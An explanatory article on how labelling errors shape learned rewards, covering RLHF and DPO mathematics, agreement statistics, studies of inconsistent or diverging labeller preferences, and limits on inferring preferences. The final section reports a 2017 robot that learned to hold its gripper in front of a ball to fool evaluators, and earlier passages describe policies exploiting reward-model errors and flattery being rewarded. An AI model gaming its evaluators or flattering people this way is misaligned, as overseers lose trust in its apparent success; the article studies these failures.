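# Label errors in the training data for learned values, and whether error-free labels are achievable at scale

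## How labels become a learned reward

Designers often want an AI system to pursue something they can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or an honest summary. They usually teach it with labels instead. A label is a labeller's recorded judgement about a training example, such as "this is a diamond" or "answer A is better than answer B". The labeller can be a person or a program. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system until its behaviour fits the labels.

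Labellers make mistakes, so some labels don't match the target, which is the concept or value that the designers want the system to learn. The labelling process is everything that determines the labels, including those mistakes. Training fits the system to the labels this process produces, and the designers hope that the system learns the target. The harm from wrong labels depends partly on how many there are and partly on what the training procedure does with each one.

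### An agent that approaches diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner described how one might train an AI to value diamonds, a thought experiment that nobody has run. He chose diamonds because they avoid the complexity of human values while still testing whether designers can give a system a particular value.

Turner's AI first learns to predict a large body of data with more than the usual amount about diamonds, which should give it an internal concept of a diamond. It also learns to move a robot body by imitating humans, some of whom were walking towards diamonds. Training then rewards the AI when it goes near a diamond. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more probable and the other actions less probable. Turner expects the easiest change to the network to be something like "if a diamond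 is near, approach it".

An agent that has only met diamonds could instead have learned "go to gems", "go to shiny objects" or "go to objects", since these rules would earn the same rewards. Turner therefore replaces the diamond with other things and penalises the agent for approaching them. These include a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object that is not a diamond, and a small object that is not a diamond. An empty scene earns neither reward nor penalty. An agent following "go to gems" would be penalised for approaching the sapphire, and one following "go to objects" would be penalised for approaching the chairs. Each reward or penalty is a label in the sense above, a judgement of whether the agent's approach was the kind the designers want.

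Turner did not require these labels to be perfect. He expected the strength of the value the agent learns to vary smoothly with the number of mistakes, except perhaps where the value is very weak. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputed this the same year.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Nobody can say what reward an essay deserves on an absolute scale, but most people can say which of two essays they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such preferences. Its statistical core is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used human choices between stretches of play to train agents on Atari games, and by 2019 researchers were applying the method to language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT followed nearly the same one. Lambert's textbook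 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026) still organises the subject around that recipe, although the leading developers have since added a great deal to it.

Before any comparisons, the developers take a model that only continues text and train it on written examples of questions and good answers. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 of these examples. The trained model can hold a conversation and is the starting point for everything below.

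A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from the public dataset PRISM, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, but that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The labeller preferred the second answer.

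The label holds very little information. It does not record why the answer was chosen, which could have been for the correct name, the caveat, or the length of the reply. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some developers ask for more detail, such as a rating on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but they commonly reduce it to a winner and a loser before training.

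Good pairs are expensive. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls data collection "a critical bottleneck", and Lambert describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones.

**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is a second network, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. Developers usually make it from a language model by replacing the part that outputs words with a part that outputs one number. The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices:

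P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A scores one point higher it is 0.73, and at three points it is 0.95. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −ln P(labelled winner preferred to labelled loser)

In this example with invented scores, A is the Ramaphosa answer from the South African pair and B is the Zuma answer. Early in training, the reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.4. The difference is −1, so the formula gives A a probability of 0.27 of winning, and the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. The algorithm changes the network so that A scores higher and B lower. Later, A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.0, which raises the probability to 0.88 and reduces the loss to 0.13.

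The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is 1 − P, so the correct label gave a push of 0.73 when the model ranked the pair backwards and gives only 0.12 once the model ranks it correctly. If the labeller had mistakenly recorded B as the winner, then with the scores at 2.0 and 0.0 that label would produce a loss of 2.13 and a push of 0.88 in the wrong direction, more than seven times the push of a correct label on the same pair. A wrong label therefore pushes hardest where the reward model has already learned the right answer. Correct labels have to outnumber wrong ones to offset this, and if about 12 per cent of the labels on comparisons like this one are wrong, the score difference settles at two points.

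The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model's scores are meaningful only as comparisons, and a score of 2.0 by itself does not make an answer good. The formula also treats all labellers as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the score difference by a number β representing each labeller's reliability. When two answers differ by two points, a labeller with β = 1 picks the better one 88 per cent of the time, a labeller with β = 0.5 does so 73 per cent of the time, and a labeller with β = 0 chooses at random. The standard recipe leaves β out, which in effect assumes that all labellers judge the same underlying quality with equal care.

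The last step trains the policy, the model that acts or answers. The developers give it new prompts (InstructGPT used 31,000), the reward model scores its responses, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. No labeller looks at these responses, so any mistakes the reward model learned from the labellers affect what the policy learns.

An unrestrained policy tends to find responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

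maximise: average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and τ sets its weight in the objective. The exact solution is a policy that multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If wrong labels raise one answer's score by one point relative to another's, this policy raises the odds of the first against the second by a factor of e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 when τ is 1 and about 22,000 when τ is 0.1. In practice, training stops well short of the exact solution, but optimising harder against the scores still increases the effect of errors in them.

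*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, in which developers have one fixed set of labelled pairs, from online RLHF, in which they collect more during training. With a fixed set, the policy can start to produce responses unlike any that labellers compared. Online RLHF costs more, but its labels cover the responses the policy gives as it changes.

### Leaving out the reward model

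In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which gets from preference pairs to a policy without a separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution above. If the best policy is the starting model reweighted by exp(r/τ), one can solve for r:

r(answer) = τ × ln(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability) + a constant for the prompt

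The constant is hard to calculate, but it cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. This leaves a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains only the policy and the starting model. The developers put this formula into the same loss as before and adjust the policy directly.

If the policy has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the logarithms of those two ratios, 2 and 0.5, differ by 1.39. With τ at 0.1, the implied score difference is 0.14 and the implied probability of the human choice is 0.53. The loss is still 0.63, so training continues to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

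DPO is much simpler to run and needs much less compute, and many openly released models have used it. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits a reward, though the reward is implicit in the policy, and Liu and colleagues note that it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumptions. A flipped label therefore skews the policy in the same way it would have skewed a reward model. But developers lose the separate reward model, which they could have tested on new examples before training any policy against it.

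### Labels without a human judge

By 2026, human comparisons are one source of labels among several. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, a fully documented recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs, then a short stage of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek R1's training relied mainly on that kind of checking. Several developers now train separate specialist models for different skills (nine for Kimi K3), then combine them into one. A single current model can therefore depend on labels from very different labellers.

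An automated labeller is a program, which may be a language model, that labels without a person judging each case. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The labelled pairs are then used in RLHF as usual. In more recent practice, the judging model gets a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artefacts. Its items range from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to the use of engaging language.

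A rule can choose the label when the instruction is mechanical. Suppose a prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Lambert describes making a pair without any judgement by asking a model for the poem once with the constraint and once without it, then recording the constrained poem as the winner. That label is correct only if the model obeyed the constraint, and the method doesn't require anyone to check.

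For mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against software tests. Developers can use the result to build preference pairs, or give it to the policy directly as the reward, without a reward model or Bradley-Terry step. The direct method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. All these labellers have faults, and a test result is also a label that can be wrong.

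### Kinds of error

A random error is a wrong label that no feature of the example predicts. In the diamond case, the trainer's thumb might slip on the reward button once in a hundred times, whatever the agent is doing. A systematic error is a wrong label that can be predicted from features of the example, as when the trainer cannot tell cubic zirconia from diamond and rewards every approach to a clear, sparkling stone.

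Random slips at that rate can't be expected to make any rule match the labels better than "approach diamonds", the rule the designers wanted. But under the zirconia mistake, "approach clear, sparkling stones" matches them better and earns more reward. This distinction is less clear in a short training run, where a few random slips will always coincide with some other pattern. In Turner's example, a reward arrives by accident while the agent is not approaching a diamond, which might weakly reinforce a habit such as turning round near walls.

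Errors also differ in direction. A false positive is a label or reward that approves something the designers do not want, as when the trainer rewards an approach to zirconia. A false negative rejects or misses something they do want. Turner's example of accidentally penalising the agent for approaching a diamond is a random false negative if the trainer's thumb slipped. If the trainer penalises every approach to an uncut diamond because it looks like gravel, the false negatives are systematic, and the agent may come to value only polished diamonds. A wrong label on a preference pair causes both kinds of error, since a label for the Zuma answer raises the score of the worse response and lowers that of the better one.

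Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data is the reverse. In the terms used here, humans make more random errors and language models more systematic ones. This is a practitioner's generalisation, not a measurement. In his chapter on collecting human preferences, Lambert also warns of labellers who favour long answers, flattering answers and answers with a good opening, so "low-bias" can at most mean less biased than a language model.

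## What makes a label correct, consistent or agreed

Someone who asks for perfect labels could want any of four things. Accuracy means that a label matches the target. Agreement means that different labellers give the same example the same label. Repeatability means that one labeller gives an example the same label on seeing it again, and coherence means that the labels in a set fit together logically. "Consistency" covers both repeatability and coherence. Designers ultimately need accuracy, which is the hardest to check because it requires some access to the target besides the labels.

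### Four awkward stones

Suppose the target is the mineral diamond, which is carbon with a particular crystal structure. The correct label for a convincing cubic zirconia is then "not a diamond", even if nobody can tell by looking. Five labellers working by eye might all call it a diamond, do so again next week, and treat every similar stone the same way. Their wrong labels would still have agreement, repeatability and coherence.

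An uncut diamond also has a definite correct label. Labellers who know diamonds only from jewellery shops would probably say it isn't a diamond, but a geologist would recognise it. The disagreement is useful here because it shows that someone has made a mistake.

A laboratory-grown diamond has the same crystal structure as a mined one. Whether "diamond" is the correct label for it depends on whether the designers want the mineral or only stones that formed in the ground. Two labellers who know exactly what the stone is can still disagree about the label, and no instrument can settle their disagreement until the designers say which they meant.

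A diamond and a good photograph of one held up to the lens might look nearly the same to a labeller who watches the agent through a camera. "This image shows a diamond" is true in both cases, but "the agent is near a diamond" is true only with the real diamond. The labeller has to know which statement to judge, and may need information that isn't in the image to judge the second.

A developer who selects labellers for repeatability could keep a less accurate labeller over a more accurate one. In a hypothetical set of 100 stones, 80 are diamonds and 20 are zirconia. One labeller calls them all diamonds, so she is right about 80 and never changes a label. Another can tell the two apart but makes random mistakes in 5 per cent of his judgements. He is right about 95 stones on average, but if he labelled them all again, he would change about 9.5 of his labels (a label changes when exactly one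 of the two passes contains a mistake, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95).

When there is a fact to get right, two conflicting labels on the same stone mean that one of them must be wrong. If there are 9.5 conflicts among 200 labels, at least 4.75 per cent of the labels are therefore errors. The same reasoning applies when two people disagree. But these checks give only a minimum error rate, because labellers can repeat and share their mistakes.

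### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of examples on which two labellers match. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who both say "diamond" nearly every time will match often without looking at the stones. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

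A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 is what chance would produce. Suppose two labellers each judge the same 100 stones:

| | Labeller 2: diamond | Labeller 2: not a diamond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeller 1: diamond** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Labeller 1: not a diamond** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 stones, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each says "diamond" 90 per cent of the time. If their labels were unrelated, they would both say "diamond" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the stones and both say "not a diamond" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the labellers had instead agreed on 45 diamonds and 45 other stones, with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

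Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone labels every example, and Krippendorff's alpha where different people label different examples.

None of these statistics measures accuracy. If two labellers call every clear, sparkling stone a diamond and reject every dull one, their kappa is 1, but they mislabel every zirconia and every uncut diamond. Pursuing agreement can even make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would accept that, so the labels poorly reflected what the public regards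 as violent.

### Three coherent labellers and a cyclic majority

Coherence matters most for comparisons. If a labeller prefers answer A to B and B to C, then preferring C to A would contradict the other two choices. A group can end up with this contradiction even though no member of it does. Suppose three people rank three answers, one caring most about detail, one about brevity and one about tone:

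| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeller 1** | A | B | C |
| **Labeller 2** | B | C | A |
| **Labeller 3** | C | A | B |

Labellers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, labellers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and labellers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together the majorities form a cycle. A reward model that gives A, B and C one score each cannot reproduce all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

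The Bradley-Terry model can still be fitted to these nine labels, but the best fit gives all three responses the same score. It therefore gives each response a 50% chance of winning any comparison, although no labeller thought any two responses were equally good. More labels from the same people, or more careful ones, would not help, because nobody has made a mistake. The developers asked for a single ranking, but the labellers rank the responses in three different ways.

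### Whether there is a fact to get wrong

A label is an error only relative to some standard. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. At one end are tasks with a single correct answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document. In the middle are tasks that guidelines can define well but that still leave some ambiguity, such as saying what a blurred image shows. At the other end are tasks such as identifying sexist language, where labellers have to draw on their own background and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement in the first kind of task as noise to remove. They want developers to keep disagreement in the other two kinds as information, though they accept that people also make careless mistakes and misread instructions in subjective tasks.

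The philosopher Steve Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that what makes a label correct depends on why labellers are consulted. He distinguishes three models, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, labellers stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case themselves. A label is wrong if the designers would have given a different one, and they may overrule it freely. Under evidence, labellers help to establish facts that don't depend on the designers, such as whether a claim is true or whether most people in a community would find a joke offensive. Under authority, labellers act as a representative sample of the public and decide how the system should behave. Their labels settle the question, so there is no outside standard of correctness, although a labeller can still select the wrong option by accident.

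The correct label for the laboratory-grown stone depends on the label's purpose. If labellers are extending the designers' judgement, they should call the stone whatever the designers would. If the label is evidence about minerals, the correct one is "diamond". If it is evidence about ordinary usage, the correct result might be that 70 per cent of people call the stone a diamond, which a single yes or no would misreport. If the public has authority over how the AI treats such stones, the public's vote decides the label.

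Coyne concludes that kappa and similar statistics make sense when labellers extend the designers' judgement or report on matters of fact. When labellers represent a varied public, low agreement may be what an accurate set of labels should show. Instructions often don't specify which role labellers should take. For example, a request to evaluate whether an output is offensive fits all three roles, so two careful labellers could answer different questions without knowing it. He proposes splitting labelling into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each.

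### Labellers who have no opinion

In any of these roles, the labeller needs a view to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labellers often have none. They start from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that, on several issues, people's answers to a political question bore little relation to their earlier answers to the same question. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because they were asked.

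Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude and place it at one end of a spectrum, where a label carries no information about what the labeller values. Constructed preferences are in the middle. People form these on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so the label carries some information, but a change of wording can reverse it. For example, people choose differently when told that 90 per cent of patients survive than when told that 10 per cent die. Genuine preferences are at the other end. They stay stable over time and across wordings, and they predict what a person does. Ghafouri and colleagues separate all three from measurement artefacts, which occur when the labeller misreads the task or the question is faulty.

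An unstable choice can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a labeller picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. They are concerned instead about labels that reflect no preference, or that depend on features such as the order of the answers.

Participants in PRISM scored model responses on a scale up to 100. The researchers searched the dataset for cases in which one person had scored the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They found 44 such conflicts, with an average gap of 35 points. They read each one and judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored a model's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral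 answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed that conflict as a constructed preference because the same person can see neutrality as fair on one occasion and evasive on another.

These 44 cases show that such labels exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected them for being conflicts. In classifying the cases, the researchers also relied on their own judgement that nobody could plausibly have a preference about, say, a greeting.

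Their other dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning and compared the two ratings each person gave. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons. The researchers also chose four pairs in which they considered one prompt clearly more harmful. In 7.9 per cent of 392 comparisons, people rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher than the other.

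In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The dataset had already excluded people who failed attention checks, and those who remained rated clear-cut prompts sensibly, which makes inattention a less likely explanation. But the evidence comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and someone who thought the wordings differed in substance would count fewer of the gaps as inconsistencies.

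Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent labellers reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of that person's ratings to get an inconsistency ratio, then split the labellers at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average.

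In the simulation behind the claim about flipped verdicts, described in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five people to rate each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6 per cent is about the sum of the two, so the effect of filtering out inconsistent labellers appears to be nearer 11 per cent. The 13-point difference that the abstract attributes to filtering is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

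The ratio also may not measure inconsistency. Li and colleagues wrote prompts to range from harmless to dangerous, so a theme such as privacy can contain both mild and serious requests. A labeller who distinguishes them well should give them very different ratings, which raises the ratio. The filter may therefore remove some people who judge severity carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on this measure would produce a better reward model.

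Repetition and rewording also miss one of the problems the paper describes. One labeller might take "helpful" to mean informative, and another might take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give perfectly repeatable labels while answering a different question from the one the designers intended. Detecting this requires other methods, such as comparing how groups respond to particular items or asking labellers what they thought the word meant.

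### Disagreement as a difference between people

Researchers who study disagreement more commonly think that labellers do have preferences, but different ones. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two preference datasets that had kept each person's label. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Leaving aside pairs for which everyone had only a slight preference or none, labellers disagreed about the better response in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement on the graded labels, measured by a kappa that counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

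The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories. Length contributed to 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, labellers split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. The prompt was ambiguous in about a fifth of cases. In one, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), and one response described itself as a reliable server while the other printed a database command line. Mistakes in the responses, which some labellers may have missed or minded less, contributed to 14 per cent of cases in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. A case could have several causes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that taste or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75 per cent of the disagreements.

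Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, use such results to argue that developers should preserve disagreement in preference data. They define an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misread instruction. On this definition, both labels in the necklace case can be legitimate. The definition is hard to apply, because a preference label doesn't record the reason for the choice. In *Diverging Preferences*, the researchers had to infer the causes from the text, and when three of them classified the same examples independently, their own kappa was just under 0.6.

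The way developers combine labels determines what happens to legitimate disagreement in training. They usually take a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one response above the other about as decisively in contested pairs as in pairs where people agreed, even when trained on every individual label. A policy trained on such scores learns one group's taste as if everyone shared it. The researchers also trained a model to predict a spread of scores for each response, and it was better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

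Li and colleagues also attribute disagreement partly to who is judging. In their data, people with more experience of online toxicity rated harm higher, and people who were more educated, male or liberal rated it lower. Personal traits explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent once the model included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27.3 per cent. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation comes from the prompts by design, which limits how much traits could explain.

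Ghafouri and colleagues, working from the same ratings, found that traits hardly predict who is inconsistent. The two results are compatible, since some people can be reliably stricter than others while everyone is inconsistent on some prompts. *Diverging Preferences* doesn't show how much of the disagreement is stable. Someone who picks the 53-word answer about necklaces may always like short answers, or may have been in a hurry. Developers can't tell which from one judgement from each of four people, and would need to ask the same people again.

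### Separating errors from preferences

Even unlimited observation of a labeller might not be enough to determine what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that tries to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. They assume the AI already knows exactly how the person would act in every situation, so it could learn nothing from further observation.

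They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns those wants into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The AI observes only the resulting behaviour, π, so any pair that satisfies p(R) = π fits the evidence perfectly. But every possible R belongs to such a pair, because there is a planner that ignores R and always outputs π.

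The labeller who calls every zirconia a diamond may want to pick out diamonds but be unable to recognise them, want to pick out sparkling stones and do so perfectly, or want to avoid sparkling stones and get it wrong every time. All three descriptions predict the same label for any stone she could be shown, but they differ on which labels are mistakes.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, which is the principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this favours the wrong pairs. Three absurd pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be:

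- a person who wants nothing, with a planner that outputs π regardless
- a person who wants to do exactly what π does at each moment, with a planner that always takes the most rewarding action
- a person who wants the reverse of that, with a planner that always takes the least rewarding action

A realistic account has to specify how strongly each bias acts and when, which should make it longer. This last step is a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments.

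The paper's other result doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any pair (p, R), reversing both the planner and the wants leaves the behaviour unchanged. The reversal adds very little to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish someone who competently pursues a goal from someone who wants the opposite and fails systematically.

The extended Bradley-Terry model, which gives each labeller a reliability number β, is a simple example of the same problem. Changing the sign of β and of every score leaves β × (r(A) − r(B)) unchanged, so a reliable labeller who likes A produces the same data as one who likes B but tends to choose the option they like less. Developers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer. No set of comparisons could establish that assumption, because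 every set fits a negative β equally well once the scores are reversed.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and they do not see their result as cause for despair. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set, together with enough data, would allow an AI to infer the rest. A follow-up post, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that simple assumptions can single out a reasonable reward function.

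Critics have also objected that the argument about simplicity would apply to physics, where its conclusion is wrong. Any history of the universe has a trivial description in which the laws of nature ignore the starting conditions and list what happened, yet physicists manage to separate laws from starting conditions. The analogy may fail if the shortest prediction of human behaviour doesn't involve wants and plans. Even if the analogy holds, ruling out the reversed pair still requires an assumption about people.

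For diamonds, the necessary assumption is easy to accept. If the designers say they want the mineral, a laboratory test can show which labels are wrong without any theory of the labeller's motives. The case is harder when labellers keep choosing longer answers, because one developer may call this a bias and correct for it, while another may conclude that people like detail. Assuming that people usually choose what they prefer supports the second reading, but that assumption fails when a bias is systematic.

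## How human labellers go wrong, and how often

People mislabel examples for many reasons, from a slip of the mouse to a badly placed camera. Knowing the reason is often more useful than knowing the number of mistakes, because the reason indicates whether the mistakes will be random or will all favour the same kind of output.

### Slips, fatigue and strain

Some labels in HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, are hard to defend. In one pair, a user asks a chatbot what to buy a dog for Christmas. The winning answer suggests talking to the dog to find out what it needs, while the losing one suggests a large bed, a throw pillow and some toys. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, asked three people to relabel 160 pairs from this dataset and explain their choices, and found other such labels. In one pair,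 the user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The winning answer suggests board games again, while the losing one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

Errors that labellers make by pressing the wrong button or losing concentration are random, so over many preference pairs they favour no particular kind of answer and don't tend towards false positives. With yes-or-no labels, the balance between false positives and false negatives depends on the mix of examples. Someone who slips 1 per cent of the time when labelling 900 bad answers and 100 good ones will make about nine false positives and one false negative.

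Fatigue is harder to classify, because a tired labeller might click at random or start to favour answers that are easy to judge. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long periods of stressful work could shift many labellers' preferences in the same direction. In the paper's model, a response's score depends on the labeller's state, and the reward model fits the choice probabilities averaged across all the states in which people worked.

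Suppose rested labellers prefer a measured reply to an effusively sympathetic one 80 per cent of the time, and strained labellers do so 40 per cent of the time. If strained labellers supply 30 per cent of the labels, the measured reply is preferred in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68 per cent of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry score difference falls from 1.39, with only rested labellers, to 0.75. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same workplace would only estimate the 68 per cent more precisely. If strained labellers supplied more than three quarters of the labels, the effusive reply would be preferred more often.

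These numbers are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they don't report a measured effect. They accept that the effect is ordinary noise that averages out if labellers' states vary independently around a stable preference. They also point out that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from people who rank chatbot answers.

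### Unclear instructions and forced choices

Yeh and colleagues deliberately gave their three labellers no strict definitions of "helpful" and "harmless", as in the original HH-RLHF procedure. Some preferred a direct answer, and others preferred a follow-up question that would help the chatbot give a better answer later. The researchers attributed 37 per cent of the disagreements to different thresholds for the same fault, 29 per cent to different criteria, 28 per cent to questions of taste and only 2 per cent to plain mislabelling.

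Much of the variation between labellers is legitimate disagreement. It becomes error when the designers had a standard in mind and didn't communicate it. A labeller who takes "helpful" to mean "answers immediately" will reject useful follow-up questions every time, which is a systematic false negative. Another labeller may make the opposite mistake. These errors may partly cancel in a large pool, but not if the instructions lead most labellers to the same misreading.

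The labelling form can also force an error. HH-RLHF labellers had to choose a winner, even between two sets of instructions for cheating in an exam. Yeh and colleagues added a "both are bad" option. Of the pairs for which most of their labellers chose it, 39 per cent were rejected because both answers gave harmful advice and 36 per cent because both contained false or irrelevant content. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in *Elephant in the Room* when they relabelled HH-RLHF with GPT-4, which they told not to choose if both answers were toxic or harmful. They classed 903 of the 2,307 pairs (39 per cent) in the harmlessness test set as toxic.

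When both answers in a pair are unacceptable, a labeller who picks a winner approves something the designers don't want, and in that sense the label is a false positive. If labellers pick arbitrarily, the errors are random and the reward model correctly learns that the two answers are about equally good. But it can't learn from the comparison that both are unacceptable.

### Confidence, length and flattery

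A labeller who doesn't know the tax rules can't tell whether an answer about them is correct, and can judge it only by surface features such as fluency, detail and confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive model outputs were and found that labellers' estimates of the number of factual errors were skewed in favour of assertive outputs. Missing knowledge therefore produces systematic errors. Most are probably confident mistakes labelled as correct, but labellers can also prefer a wrong answer without caveats to a correct one with honest caveats.

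Length can also mislead labellers. A long answer is more likely to include whatever the labeller hoped to see, and the labeller may not have time to check all of it. Some users want the detail, but when the extra text is padding, a vote for the answer is a false positive, and the answer's length predicts the error.

People also tend to like answers that agree with them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that responses were more likely to be preferred when they matched the user's views. This leads to label errors when the user is wrong, because a labeller who shares the mistake, or who wants the chatbot to be agreeable, approves a false answer. These false positives are systematic too, and they favour flattery.

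### The gripper in front of the ball

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to place its gripper between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding it. The people watching approved because they couldn't judge depth from a single flat image. To remedy this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene as depth cues (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

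More careful labellers would probably have made the same mistake, since everything in the video was consistent with a grasp. The photograph of a diamond held up to the lens poses the same problem.

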